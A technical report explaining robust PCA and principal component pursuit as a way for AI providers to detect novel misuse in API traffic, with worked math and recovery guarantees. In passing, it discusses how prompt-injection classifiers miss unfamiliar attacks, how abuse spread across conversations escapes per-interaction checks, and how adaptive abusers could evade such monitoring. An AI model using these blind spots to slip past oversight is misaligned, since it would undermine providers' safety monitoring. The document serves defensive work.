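# Robust PCA for Finding Novel Misuse in AI API Traffic: How It Works and Where Its Assumptions Fail

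## The idea: separating ordinary API use from unusual use without labelled attacks

Robust principal component analysis, or robust PCA, splits a table of numbers into two tables that add up to it. In the first, every row is a blend of a few common patterns. The second is nearly all zeros and holds the isolated entries that those patterns do not explain. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009) proved in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* that a computer can recover both tables exactly under certain conditions. One of their examples was surveillance video, where the first table holds the still background and the second holds whatever moves in front of it.

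A company that sells access to a large language model can record the requests that customers' programs send through its application programming interface (API), and the resulting tables might split in the same way. Most of the traffic is ordinary, but some is misuse, and some of that misuse is new. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm and presents its cases as the "most notable and novel" activity Anthropic had found. Nobody can collect training examples of an abuse that no one has tried yet, so the proposal is to treat ordinary traffic as the background, subtract it, and look at what remains.

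### What a provider can measure

The simplest measurements come from metering. OpenAI's *Usage*, the reference page for its usage API, lists requests, input and output tokens (the word fragments providers use to count text), tokens served from a cache, images, seconds of audio, web searches, file searches and sessions in which the model ran code. The figures are grouped by time interval, and customers can break most of them down by API key, user, project or model. Providers can also see how accounts connect and pay. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the signals included IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

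The text itself is harder to obtain. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Approved customers can have their content excluded, which leaves little beyond usage data to analyze. How much content a provider should keep is disputed. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had imposed 30-day retention on business users of its most capable models. Anthropic has since begun to relax that rule.

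Where the text is available, software can turn it into columns of a table. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an Anthropic system that extracts the topic, language and number of turns of each conversation. The system then converts each topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups the descriptions into thousands of categories. The published results cover only consumer conversations, though Anthropic also runs the system on part of its API traffic for safety investigations.

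### Why a trained classifier can miss a new kind of attack

Providers already screen traffic with classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to score a prompt or response for known kinds of harm. According to Microsoft, abuse monitoring in its Azure OpenAI service also scores a customer's usage over time, but this score draws on how often and how severely the classifiers flag that customer. A harm for which no classifier exists may therefore have little effect on either score.

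Classifiers tend to do worse on attacks that are less like the ones they were trained on. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into a model's input to override the ones it already has. A classifier fine-tuned on synthetic attacks caught every attack that used new templates for known tricks, such as encoding an instruction or splitting it into pieces, and its overall accuracy was 97.6%. On a public collection of human-written injections, the same classifier and one from the company ProtectAI each caught fewer than half, while a classifier trained on other examples from that collection caught 98.3%.

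*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found a similar gap across 18 datasets. It compared the usual test, which mixes the datasets and holds back some prompts from each, with a stricter test that holds back a whole dataset. The usual test overstated performance by 8.0 to 16.5 points of AUC, which is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This was partly because 28 to 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. A high score on familiar data is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar data, though this doesn't prove that a classifier will miss any given new attack. Live systems have such gaps too. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, though the company's rules covered translations.

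A classifier can also miss misuse spread across several conversations if it evaluates each one separately. An OpenAI executive quoted by Axios gave the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be innocent on its own. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its existing safety systems for customers with zero retention evaluate each interaction individually. A provider could instead train a classifier on whole histories, but it would then need labelled histories of that kind of abuse.

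Paffenroth, Kay and Servi (2018), in *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks*, model the normal operation of a computer network and define any departure from it as an anomaly, without using a template of an attack. Their example is the port scan, a probe for open entry points on a machine, which is suspicious on most networks but normal on one whose own security software scans ports routinely. Unlike a classifier, which measures resemblance to known misuse, an anomaly detector measures distance from ordinary use, so its output depends on who else is in the data.

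### Patterns, rank and residuals

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Here is a very small one, with invented weekly request counts for three accounts:

| Account | Debugging | Code review | Translation | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Account C is twice A plus B. Two patterns, one for coding and one for writing, are enough to build every row, so the matrix has rank 2. A matrix is low-rank when it needs few patterns compared with its number of rows and columns.

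The singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, breaks any matrix into patterns at right angles to one another and gives each a size, called its singular value, that measures how much the pattern contributes to the matrix. For this table the singular values are about 10.4, 3.3 and 0. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Real data contain noise, so none of the values is exactly zero, and "close to low-rank" means that a few are large and the rest are small.

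Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the few largest patterns in the table and drops the others. Of all tables of the chosen rank, the result has the smallest sum of squared differences from the original entries. The normal subspace is the set of all mixtures of the patterns PCA keeps. A row's residual is what remains after subtracting the nearest mixture, and a simple detector flags rows with large residuals.

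Suppose that C's translation count jumps from 1 to 21, so that its row reads 8, 4, 21, 3. If the analyst already knows the two patterns, the nearest mixture is twice A plus three times B, or 8, 4, 3, 9. The residual is 0, 0, 18, −6. It shows the surplus of translation, but also a shortage of letters, although C's letter count did not change. This happens because least squares minimizes the sum of squared errors, which is lower for errors of 18 and 6 than for a single error of 20.

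The problem gets worse if the analyst learns the patterns from the altered table. The singular values are now about 23.1, 4.2 and 2.8. PCA with two patterns leaves a residual of size 2.8 for the entire table (the square root of the summed squares), although the change was 20. The outlier has pulled the patterns towards itself, so little of it remains in the residual. As Candès and colleagues point out, one grossly corrupted entry can push PCA's estimate arbitrarily far from the truth.

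Ideally, the low-rank part, L, would be the original table, and the sparse part, S, would be empty except for a single 20. Robust PCA looks for such a split by solving an optimisation problem called principal component pursuit. Three rows are far too few to guarantee this result, but with thousands of accounts, the many unaltered rows can determine the patterns.

### Three ways to build the traffic matrix

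What counts as an anomaly depends on what the rows are.

In the rest of this report, each row of the data matrix is an account and each column is a measured feature. An account is anomalous if it does far more or less of something than its mixture of ordinary patterns would predict. High volume is not necessarily anomalous, since a large software firm may use the API in the same proportions as a small one, at fifty times the volume. A coding account that suddenly runs thousands of web searches would be anomalous if other coding accounts do not do the same.

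If each row covers a time period, such as an hour, the ordinary patterns are regular cycles such as working days, weekends and overnight batch jobs. An anomaly is an hour in which some feature departs from its usual pattern, for instance when output tokens triple at 3 a.m. while the number of requests stays flat. This arrangement is the most similar to the surveillance video, with hours in place of frames. It could reveal a burst spread thinly over many accounts, but the flagged hour would not identify those accounts.

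The last design has a row for each request and a column for each dimension of its embedding. An anomaly is a request whose embedding lies away from the directions along which ordinary requests vary. A single embedding dimension rarely has a meaning a person can name, so an investigator would learn little from one non-zero entry in S and would have to read the request itself. Paffenroth and colleagues built a comparable matrix from network data, with 94 features for each of 8,322 packets, but their features (addresses, ports, protocols and packet length) were readable.

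Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, also embed each query sent to a language model's API, but they compare windows of 1,500 queries with past benign traffic instead of judging each query separately, and they do not use PCA. They use windows because queries sent to copy a model often look harmless individually. They set their alarm threshold by comparing benign traffic with other benign traffic, so they need no labelled attacks.

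### The running example

A provider with 10,000 accounts might sort a week's requests into 500 categories, such as debugging web applications, translating contracts or summarising medical papers. The traffic matrix would have a row for each account and a column for each category, giving five million entries. *Clio* showed that thousands of categories are feasible, but this example uses 500 to keep the arithmetic simple.

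Each entry is the account's weekly number of requests in that category, standardised by subtracting the average over all accounts and dividing by the standard deviation across accounts. If accounts average 40 debugging requests with a standard deviation of 25, an account with 115 gets a 3. Without this step, the busiest categories would dominate the patterns, and an unusual surge in a quiet category would be hard to detect.

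Suppose ordinary use consists of combinations of 20 patterns. Describing each account then takes 20 numbers, one for the amount of each pattern, and describing each pattern takes 500, for a total of 210,000 numbers instead of five million. Robust PCA would put this compact description in L. If an account had a typical coding profile except for one category, where its use was nine standard deviations above what that profile implies, S would hold a 9 for that account and category, and an investigator would know where to start reading.

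### Six premises

For the provider in this example, the case for robust PCA rests on six premises.

1. **Ordinary traffic is close to low-rank.** Legitimate accounts must be near-mixtures of far fewer than 500 patterns. If their habits varied independently in every category, there would be no common background to subtract.

2. **The low-rank part is incoherent**, meaning that its patterns spread over many accounts and categories. Otherwise a legitimate pattern confined to a few entries could pass for a deviation.

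3. **Misuse is sparse and scattered.** It must touch a small share of the five million entries, and not in a regular arrangement. Candès and colleagues assume in their proof that the positions of the deviations are random.

4. **This stays true when abusers adapt.** People walking past a camera do not rearrange themselves to look like the wall behind them. An abuser who suspects monitoring can change what each account asks for, how much and when.

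5. **What lands in the sparse part is mostly misuse.** The mathematics separates regular from irregular and is silent on harm. A law firm that takes on its first patent case may also produce an isolated spike.

6. **The method can be tuned without labelled attacks.** The optimisation has a weight, lambda, that sets how costly it is to put an entry in S. Candès and colleagues derive a value from the size of the table alone, which for 10,000 accounts and 500 categories is 0.01. Paffenroth and colleagues chose lambda and their alarm threshold by checking performance on labelled attacks, and then tested both on an attack of a different kind.

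## How principal component pursuit splits a matrix

Adding 10 to the top left corner of a four-by-four table of ones makes that entry 11. A person immediately sees a background of ones with one spike, but PCA with a single pattern doesn't separate the two. Its fit puts 10.89 in the corner, leaving a residual of only 0.11. Of the fifteen unaltered entries, the six that share a row or column with the corner have residuals of about 0.30, and the other nine have residuals of about 0.84. A detector that flags large residuals would flag those nine entries and miss the altered one.

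As with the surge in translation requests, this happens because the fit minimises squared error. Keeping the flat background would give a squared error of 100 at the corner alone, while shifting the pattern towards the corner value reduces the total for the whole table to about 7. Subtracting each column's average first, as analysts usually do, makes the problem worse in this example. Only the first column is then non-zero, so one pattern reproduces the table perfectly and the spike leaves no residual.

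### Two sums in place of two counts

The natural approach is to look for an L of the lowest possible rank and an S with the fewest non-zero entries that add up to the data matrix M. Both quantities are counts, which are hard to minimise. Changing an entry of S from 0 to 0.001 raises the count as much as changing it to 1,000, so small adjustments don't show a solver which direction to move in, and it has to search through combinations. *Low-Rank Modeling and Its Applications in Image Analysis* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2014) points out that minimising rank is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

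Principal component pursuit (PCP) replaces each count with a sum:

minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M

Here ‖L‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of L's singular values, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of S's entries. The parameter λ sets the weight of ‖S‖₁ relative to ‖L‖∗. The problem is now convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is optimal.

Principal component pursuit uses these two sums because they are convex replacements for counts of nonzero values. For a single number x between −1 and 1, the count is 0 if x is zero and 1 otherwise, and the absolute value of x is the highest convex curve that never rises above that count. The nuclear norm applies the same replacement to the singular values, since the rank is the number of them that are nonzero. Both sums also favor exact zeros. Reducing a value from 0.1 to 0 lowers the sum as much as reducing one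 from 10.1 to 10. With squares, the first reduction would lower the sum by only 0.01 and the second by 2.01, so there would be little benefit in reaching zero.

In the four-by-four table, with lambda set to 0.5, the objective for the intended split is 9. The nuclear norm of the ones contributes 4 and the spike contributes 5. Putting everything in L gives an objective of 14, the sum of the singular values 11.36 and 2.64. Putting everything in S gives 13.

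A short proof shows that no split, among those three or any others, has an objective below 9. It uses a table Y with 1/2 in the corner, 1/6 in the six other entries of the corner's row and column, and 5/18 in the remaining nine. The largest singular value of Y is 1, and none of its entries exceeds lambda. For any table with those two properties, multiplying its entries by the matching entries of M and adding up the products gives a lower bound on the objective. Here the bound is 5.5 + 1 + 2.5 = 9. The bound also has enough slack that no other split reaches 9, so PCP recovers the ones and the spike exactly.

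### Raising and lowering lambda

Each unit of the spike adds 1 to the objective if it stays in L and lambda if it moves to S. When lambda is above 1, the spike stays in L and S is empty. Moving the whole background of ones from L to S subtracts 4 from the objective and adds 16 times lambda, so everything ends up in S when lambda is below 0.25. The split is exact when lambda is between 0.25 and 1. The default lambda that Candès and colleagues derive from their recovery theorem is one over the square root of the longer side, which is 0.5 here.

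The same penalties explain the split in the example with 10,000 accounts and 500 categories, where the default lambda is 0.01. A pattern that adds 1 to every entry incurs a penalty of about 2,236 in L and 50,000 in S. A lone entry of 9 in an otherwise empty table incurs a penalty of 9 in L and 0.09 in S. Broad regularities therefore go to L and isolated spikes to S. Where patterns between these extremes go depends more on lambda. A higher lambda gives fewer deviations and a background of higher rank, so L may absorb some misuse as another pattern. A lower lambda fills S with ordinary variation that an investigator then has to read.

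Candès and colleagues treat their default lambda as a rule of thumb. They write that a larger lambda can recover an L of higher rank if S is known to be very sparse. On one of their surveillance videos, doubling the default gave a slightly better picture. API traffic produces no picture to inspect, so a provider will find it harder to tell whether changing lambda has helped.

### The algorithm, step by step

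In 2010, general-purpose convex solvers on an ordinary computer could handle PCP only for matrices up to about 100 by 100. An early specialised method needed around 10,000 iterations and took eight hours on an 800 by 800 matrix. PCP became practical with the augmented Lagrangian method, which Lin, Chen and Ma adapted to this problem in *The Augmented Lagrange Multiplier Method for Exact Recovery of Corrupted Low-Rank Matrices* (2010).

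The method lets L + S differ from M for a while and charges for the difference. There are two charges. One is the squared mismatch, multiplied by half of a positive number μ. The other comes from a table of multipliers, Y, which accumulates the mismatch from earlier rounds and acts as a price on each entry. S and Y start at zero in the simplest version, and each round has three steps:

1. **Singular value thresholding.** Compute the singular value decomposition of M − S + Y/μ. Subtract 1/μ from every singular value, replace any negative result with zero, and put the matrix back together. The result is the new L. Weak patterns vanish, which keeps the rank low.
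2. **Soft thresholding.** Compute M − L + Y/μ and move every entry towards zero by λ/μ. Entries smaller than that become exactly zero. The result is the new S.
3. **Multiplier update.** Add μ(M − L − S) to Y. Where L and S together still fall short of M, the price of falling short goes up.

Each of the first two steps finds the exact best choice for one table while the other stays fixed. The rounds stop when the mismatch is negligible, which Candès and colleagues define as at most one ten-millionth of the size of M.

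On the four-by-four table, their rule for choosing μ gives 2/13, so the thresholds are 6.5 for singular values and 3.25 for entries. In the first round, the singular values 11.36 and 2.64 shrink to 4.86 and 0. The corner of L is then 4.66, which leaves a remainder of 6.34, and soft thresholding reduces this to 3.09. Every other remainder is below 1, so it becomes zero. After one round, S has its only non-zero entry in the right place, but at less than a third of the right size. The multipliers correct this over the next three rounds, as the corner of S rises to 6.1, 9.0 and 10.4, and it later settles at 10.

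Lin and colleagues speed this up by increasing μ from round to round. They prove that the method still converges to the optimum if μ does not grow too fast, and that it may otherwise converge to a wrong answer. In their simulations, this version was at least five times faster than the best earlier algorithm.

### What it costs with millions of accounts

The singular value decomposition accounts for nearly all the computation, since soft thresholding and the multiplier update process each entry only once. For a table with m accounts and n features, where m is larger, a full decomposition takes on the order of m × n² operations, or 2.5 billion for the 10,000 accounts in the example. But the algorithm needs only the patterns that survive the threshold, and finding r of them takes on the order of m × n × r operations. This saves time only when r is small. Lin and colleagues found that computing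 more than about a fifth of the patterns was often slower than computing all of them. Traffic that is far from low-rank would therefore slow the method down as well as undermine its results.

The number of rounds varies widely. On random test matrices, Candès and colleagues needed at most 17 rounds regardless of size, and a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix took about three minutes. An airport video with 25,344 pixels and 200 frames, which has almost exactly as many entries as the example with 10,000 accounts, took 806 rounds and 43 minutes on a desktop computer of the time. They suggest that real data need more rounds because they deviate slightly from the ideal model, and API traffic will surely deviate too. They also report that the faster variant found a visually similar split of the video in fewer than 50 rounds.

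With ten million accounts and 500 categories, each full table takes 40 gigabytes at eight bytes per number, and the algorithm has to hold at least M and Y. The work can be divided among many machines because the table is tall and narrow. The patterns across categories can be computed from a 500 by 500 table of products between columns, and each machine can compute the contribution from its own share of the accounts. The other two steps don't combine data from different accounts. A weekly run over millions of accounts is therefore a large but realistic computing job, but monitoring that has to react within minutes needs a different design.

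### Small noise everywhere: stable PCP

PCP requires L and S to add up to M exactly, but real request counts fluctuate. A customer whose usual mixture implies 40 debugging requests might make 37 one week and 44 the next, and most of the five million entries deviate in a similar way. PCP has to fit these deviations into L or S, so either S fills up with small values or the rank of L rises.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, add a third part, so that M is the sum of L, S and a table of small noise. They minimise the same objective but require only that L + S come within a distance δ of M, where δ bounds the total size of the noise. Under the same conditions as for PCP, they prove that the error in L and S is at most proportional to δ. For a 500 by 500 table, however, their bound on the total error is nearly 9,000 times δ, which is too loose to predict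 how accurate a particular split will be. A provider also has to estimate the noise level, which is one more setting to choose without labelled attacks.

Solvers often turn the limit on noise into a penalty, and soft thresholding then leaves the entries of S somewhat too small. *Robust Principal Component Analysis via ℓ₀ Alternating Minimization* (2026) avoids this by going back to the count of non-zero entries and using hard thresholding, which doesn't shrink the deviations it keeps. However, the analyst then has to set a limit on the rank of L beforehand, and the problem is no longer convex.

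### Flagging whole accounts: outlier pursuit

An account that someone has taken over, or opened only for abuse, may look abnormal in most categories. PCP penalises each of those entries separately. *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit* (Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi, 2010) instead penalises the account's row as a unit. It writes M as L + C, where C is zero except in the rows of a few outlying accounts. (The paper puts data points in columns, so a table with accounts as rows has to be transposed to match its notation.) Outlier pursuit minimises the nuclear norm of L plus lambda times the sum of the lengths of C's rows, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The only change to the algorithm is that thresholding now shortens whole rows and sets any row shorter than the threshold to zero.

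Under suitable conditions, outlier pursuit identifies exactly which accounts are outliers and recovers the normal subspace. The outliers can take any values as long as they are few enough and lie outside that subspace. With 20 patterns spread as evenly as possible over the accounts, the theorem guarantees success when up to 0.37% of accounts are outliers, or 37 out of 10,000. Xu and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee success once outliers make up 1 in 21 accounts. Between those two shares, success depends on the data. In their simulations with 400 points, the method succeeded with 100 random outliers at rank 20, but only with far fewer when all the outliers were identical.

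Another of their experiments is closer to the provider's situation. They mixed 220 images of handwritten ones with 11 images of sevens, gave the algorithm no labels, and ranked the images by the length of their rows in C. All 11 sevens stood out, but so did two unusually written ones, which are comparable to legitimate customers with odd habits.

Outlier pursuit gives investigators less information than PCP about what an account did wrong. It identifies the account, but they have to find the suspicious category by other means. When a whole row is corrupt, the account's ordinary behaviour cannot be known, and Xu and colleagues do not try to recover it. Rotating the feature axes does not change the result of outlier pursuit, but it does change PCP's. Outlier pursuit therefore suits embeddings better, because their individual dimensions mean little, while PCP is better for named categories.

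Outlier pursuit is also slow. *D-SLR* (Szolnoky, 2026) used it to compress the embedding table of a small language model, which took the equivalent of 174 decompositions and about 70 minutes. The paper's own method either stores a row unchanged or fits it with the shared patterns, never both, and needed three decompositions and a minute. It works best on tall tables, such as traffic matrices. But it chooses which rows to store in order to make the table smaller, and does not guarantee that they are the true outliers.

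### The other meaning of "robust PCA"

Statisticians used the name "robust PCA" long before PCP, for methods that find the normal subspace without letting a minority of outlying rows distort it. One well-known method, PCA-GRID, looks for directions along which the data vary most, using a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. Another, ROBPCA, as *Analysis of travel activity determinants using robust statistics* (2017) describes it, first projects the data onto many directions and scores how far out each row lies. It runs ordinary PCA on the least outlying rows, at least half of the total, then refines the subspace and estimates the centre and spread of the data within it. If it uses only half of the rows, it can withstand nearly half of all rows being outliers, even if the outliers form a tight cluster.

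These methods do not split M into two tables. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) uses one of them, ROBPCA, to identify outliers by plotting how far each row lies from the subspace, so Xu and colleagues' claim that none of the methods even tried to identify outliers is too strong. But ROBPCA gives a distance for each row, not a sparse table of deviating entries.

The difference matters most when odd entries are scattered over many accounts. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, explain that the older methods need at least half of the rows to be entirely clean. If 5% of entries are bad, 51% of rows are spoiled with 14 columns and 97% with 70. With 500 categories, about 63% of accounts would be affected if only 0.2% of entries were odd. That is a small amount of corruption for PCP, but ROBPCA would no longer have a clean majority of accounts to start from.

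Newer statistical methods have narrowed the gap. For example, *Robust Principal Components by Casewise and Cellwise Weighting* (Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2024) describes cellPCA, which handles outlying rows, outlying entries and missing values together. It helps to reserve the name "robust PCA" for the split into L and S, and to call ROBPCA and PCA-GRID "older robust estimators", because a good result for one family is little evidence about how well the other works.

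### Versions for streaming data

PCP needs the whole table at once because the nuclear norm depends on all the rows together. *Online Robust Principal Component Analysis with Change Point Detection* (2017) describes an algorithm by Feng and colleagues that avoids this problem and processes each account's row as it arrives. The algorithm keeps a current set of patterns. For each new row, it finds the mixture of those patterns and the sparse remainder that together best explain the row, then adjusts the patterns slightly and discards the row. With 20 patterns and 500 categories, it stores about 20,000 numbers, regardless of the number of accounts.

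This version gives every past row equal weight, so it assumes that the normal subspace doesn't change. *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection and Data Imputation in Seasonal Time Series* (2022) calls that assumption restrictive and uses a moving window of recent data instead. NORST tracks a slowly changing subspace, and *Nearly Optimal Robust Subspace Tracking* (2017) proves a guarantee for it that holds after a finite number of observations. But API traffic may not change slowly, because thousands of customers can change how they use the API within days of a new model or feature release. Much of that legitimate change will end up in the sparse part until the learned subspace adjusts.

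## What the recovery guarantees require

For the four-by-four table, one auxiliary table Y was enough to prove that PCP recovers the ones and the spike. A provider can't write out such a proof for real traffic because it doesn't know the true L and S. The recovery theorems instead describe properties of L and S under which such a proof must exist, and the provider can consider whether its traffic plausibly has them.

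### Two tables that no method can split

Some matrices have no single correct split into L and S. Candès and colleagues give the example of a matrix with a one in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else. It has rank 1 and only one non-zero entry, so it could be all L or all S. The equivalent in a traffic matrix is a customer who uses only one category, which no other customer uses. PCP puts this entry in S when lambda is below 1 because the penalty is smaller there, but that placement is not evidence that the customer is unusual.

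*Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2009) gives another example, in which S's first column is the negative of L's and its other entries are zero. The sum then has zeros in its first column and matches L everywhere else, so a reasonable split would treat the whole sum as low-rank and leave S empty. In API traffic, the same problem arises if the software that sorts requests stops recognising one category, because the raw counts then look just like those of a provider whose customers never used that category. It can also happen in a row. If someone takes over an account and their use of it is a mixture of ordinary patterns, that week's table holds no trace of the change.

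The theorems exclude the first case by requiring that L not be concentrated in a few entries, and the second by requiring that S not fill whole rows or columns.

### Incoherence

The condition on L uses its singular value decomposition, L = UΣV\*, where the star means transpose. If L has rank r, then U has a row for each of the n₁ accounts, V has a row for each of the n₂ categories, and both have r columns of length 1 at right angles to one another. Σ holds the singular values. U\*eᵢ is the row of U that belongs to account i, and V\*eⱼ is the row of V that belongs to category j. L is incoherent with parameter μ if

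maxᵢ ‖U\*eᵢ‖² ≤ μr/n₁ and maxⱼ ‖V\*eⱼ‖² ≤ μr/n₂,

and if

‖UV\*‖∞ ≤ √(μr/(n₁n₂)),

where ‖UV\*‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry in UV\*. (This μ has nothing to do with the μ in the algorithm.)

The squared entries of U add up to r, so the average account has a share of r/n₁. The first inequality limits the largest share to μ times the average. μ is never below 1, and it can equal 1 if all accounts and categories contribute equally. An account's share is at most 1, which it reaches when the account has a pattern entirely to itself. The last inequality applies the same limit to single entries of UV\*, which is L with every singular value set to 1. These conditions do not depend on the singular values, so a weak pattern is as acceptable as a strong one.

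### The theorem

Candès and colleagues assume that L satisfies these inequalities and that the support of S is equally likely to be any set of m positions in the table. Let n₍₁₎ be the longer side of the table and n₍₂₎ the shorter. Their Theorem 1.1 then states that PCP with λ = 1/√n₍₁₎ returns exactly L and S, with probability at least 1 − c·n₍₁₎⁻¹⁰, provided that

rank(L) ≤ ρᵣ · n₍₂₎ / (μ (log n₍₁₎)²) and m ≤ ρₛ · n₁n₂.

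The logarithm is natural. The positive constants c, ρᵣ and ρₛ are the same for all matrices, but the theorem does not give their values.

The probability refers only to the positions of the deviations. Their sizes are arbitrary, so an entry that is off by 1,000 is no harder to recover than one that is off by 1. Their signs are arbitrary too, which matters because misuse mostly raises counts. Candès and colleagues first prove the result for random signs, then show that fixed signs reduce the permitted share of deviations by at most half. They also prove that if PCP splits a table exactly, it still does so when some of the deviations are removed.

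### How a certificate proves exactness

The proof generalises the argument for the four-by-four table. It needs a table Y, called a dual certificate, with these properties:

- Y equals UV\* + W, where the rows and columns of W are at right angles to L's patterns.
- The largest singular value of W is below 1.
- On the support of S, each entry of Y is lambda or minus lambda, with the same sign as the entry of S.
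- Everywhere else, the entries of Y are smaller than lambda in absolute value.

In the small example, lambda is 1/2 and every entry of UV\* is 1/4. W has 1/4 in the corner, −1/12 in the other entries of the corner's row and column, and 1/36 in the remaining nine entries. Its largest singular value is 1/3.

Any other split adds some table H to L and subtracts it from S. If a certificate exists, this change raises the objective unless H is zero outside the support of S and is also a sum of two tables, one built from L's row patterns and the other from its column patterns. If only the zero table meets both conditions, the true split is the unique optimum. In the example with a single one in the corner, that matrix meets both conditions, so the argument does not establish uniqueness.

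Most of the proof shows that a certificate exists. Candès and colleagues build part of W using the "golfing scheme", which the physicist David Gross devised for a related problem. The scheme makes a series of corrections, each based on a fresh random sample of the unaltered entries. For 10,000 accounts it makes 20 corrections, and each shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor because a random sample resembles the whole. A least-squares step then supplies the right signs on the altered entries. If the deviations form a block, the unaltered entries are no longer a random sample and this construction fails.

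### The guarantee for 10,000 accounts and 500 categories

In the running example, the longer side is 10,000, and the square of its natural logarithm is about 84.8. The rank of L can therefore be at most 500/84.8 = 5.9 times ρᵣ/μ. Even with perfect incoherence (μ = 1), the 20 patterns would need a ρᵣ of at least 3.4. The proof works only if ρᵣ is "sufficiently small", so there is little reason to expect a value that high. When the theorem does apply, the chance of failure is at most c/10⁴⁰.

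Adding accounts would lower the bound, because it grows with the shorter side of the table and shrinks as the longer side grows. With ten million accounts, the figure falls from 5.9 to 1.9. Finer categories would help if the number of patterns didn't grow as well. With 5,000 categories, the figure for 10,000 accounts would rise to 59.

PCP does better in simulations than the theorem guarantees. Candès and colleagues altered 25,000 of the 250,000 entries of a random 500 by 500 matrix of rank 25. PCP found the correct rank and the correct number of deviations, and the relative error in L was about one in a million. The theorem would cover this case only if ρᵣ were at least 1.9. But the test was favourable, because the simulated patterns were spread evenly and the deviations were random.

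### One large customer

Suppose the background has rank 10 and one large customer forms a component alone, sharing no pattern with any other customer. Its row in U then has length 1, so the first inequality requires 1 ≤ 10μ/10,000, which makes μ at least 1,000. The bound on the rank falls to 0.0059 times ρᵣ, which is below one for any plausible ρᵣ, so the theorem would not cover even a background with a single pattern. If the customer also uses only one category, UV\* has an entry of size 1, and the last inequality requires μ to be at least 500,000.

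PCP may still work on a table that does not meet the theorem's conditions, because those conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the airport video, people occupy connected patches of the picture, so the support is not random, yet PCP still separated them from the background. Finding out what happens to the large customer therefore requires examining PCP's optimum directly.

Every split that PCP returns has a certificate like the one above, except that entries off the support may equal lambda and W's largest singular value may equal 1. In the example, each row of Y has 500 entries of at most 0.01, so its length is at most 0.01 × √500, or about 0.22. Because W is at right angles to the patterns, an account's row in U cannot be longer than its row in Y. An account's share is the squared length of its row in U, so at the default lambda PCP never returns a background in which one account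 has a share above 5%. The customer with its own pattern has a share of 100% in the true background, so at least some of its ordinary use must end up in S as a false alarm. The background for the other 9,999 accounts may still be right.

Volume alone can have the same effect. If every ordinary account makes 10 requests in each category and one firm makes 500 in each, the table has rank 1 and contains no deviations, but the firm's share is 20%. The optimal split leaves about 229 of the firm's 500 requests per category in L and moves the other 271 to S. Dividing each row by the account's total requests solves this problem because it makes all the rows identical. It doesn't help the customer with its own pattern, because no other account shares that pattern even after rescaling.

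### Guarantees without random positions

Misuse has no reason to land on random entries, so guarantees that hold for any arrangement of deviations would be more useful. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved one at about the same time. Let d be the largest number of non-zero entries in any row or column of S, and let inc(L) be the length of the longest row in U or V. PCP recovers both parts exactly, for a suitable lambda, if

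d × inc(L) < 1/12.

This follows from a more general condition, which requires the product of two quantities to be below 1/6. The first measures how large the singular values of a table with S's support can be, and the second measures how concentrated a table built from L's patterns can be. When the same non-zero matrix is used as both L and S, the product is at least 1, so no matrix can be both low-rank and sparse enough to meet the condition.

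The condition is deterministic and has no unspecified constants, but it is very strict. With 500 categories and rank r, inc(L) is at least √(r/500). At rank 20 this is 0.2, so the condition fails if even one entry deviates. Candès and colleagues point out that for square matrices, the fraction of entries allowed to deviate approaches zero as the matrix grows.

Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2010), in *Robust Matrix Decomposition with Outliers*, allow many more. If the patterns are spread perfectly evenly, up to 1/(15r) of the entries in each row and each column can deviate, in any arrangement. The allowance shrinks in proportion as the patterns become less even. For the table of 10,000 accounts and 500 categories, the two results permit the following numbers of deviations in the ideal case:

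| Rank of L | Chandrasekaran and colleagues, per account and per category | Hsu and colleagues, per account | Hsu and colleagues, per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33 | 666 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 222 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 133 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 66 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 33 |
| 34 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

At rank 20, 33 accounts could deviate in the same category, even if one abuser had chosen them all, as long as each deviates in no other. This is the only guarantee discussed here that covers the running example with explicit numbers. But a pattern that gives some category slightly more than its even share can reduce the number of deviations allowed per account from one to zero. Neither result holds if a customer has a pattern of its own.

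Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove their result for square matrices and write that it extends to rectangular ones if the longer side replaces the side of the square. With 10,000 in place of 500, rank 20 would allow one deviation per account. Hsu and colleagues also object to this claim, arguing that the shorter side should be used because U and V have different numbers of rows. They seem to be right, since the rows of V cannot all be shorter than √(r/500), however many accounts there are.

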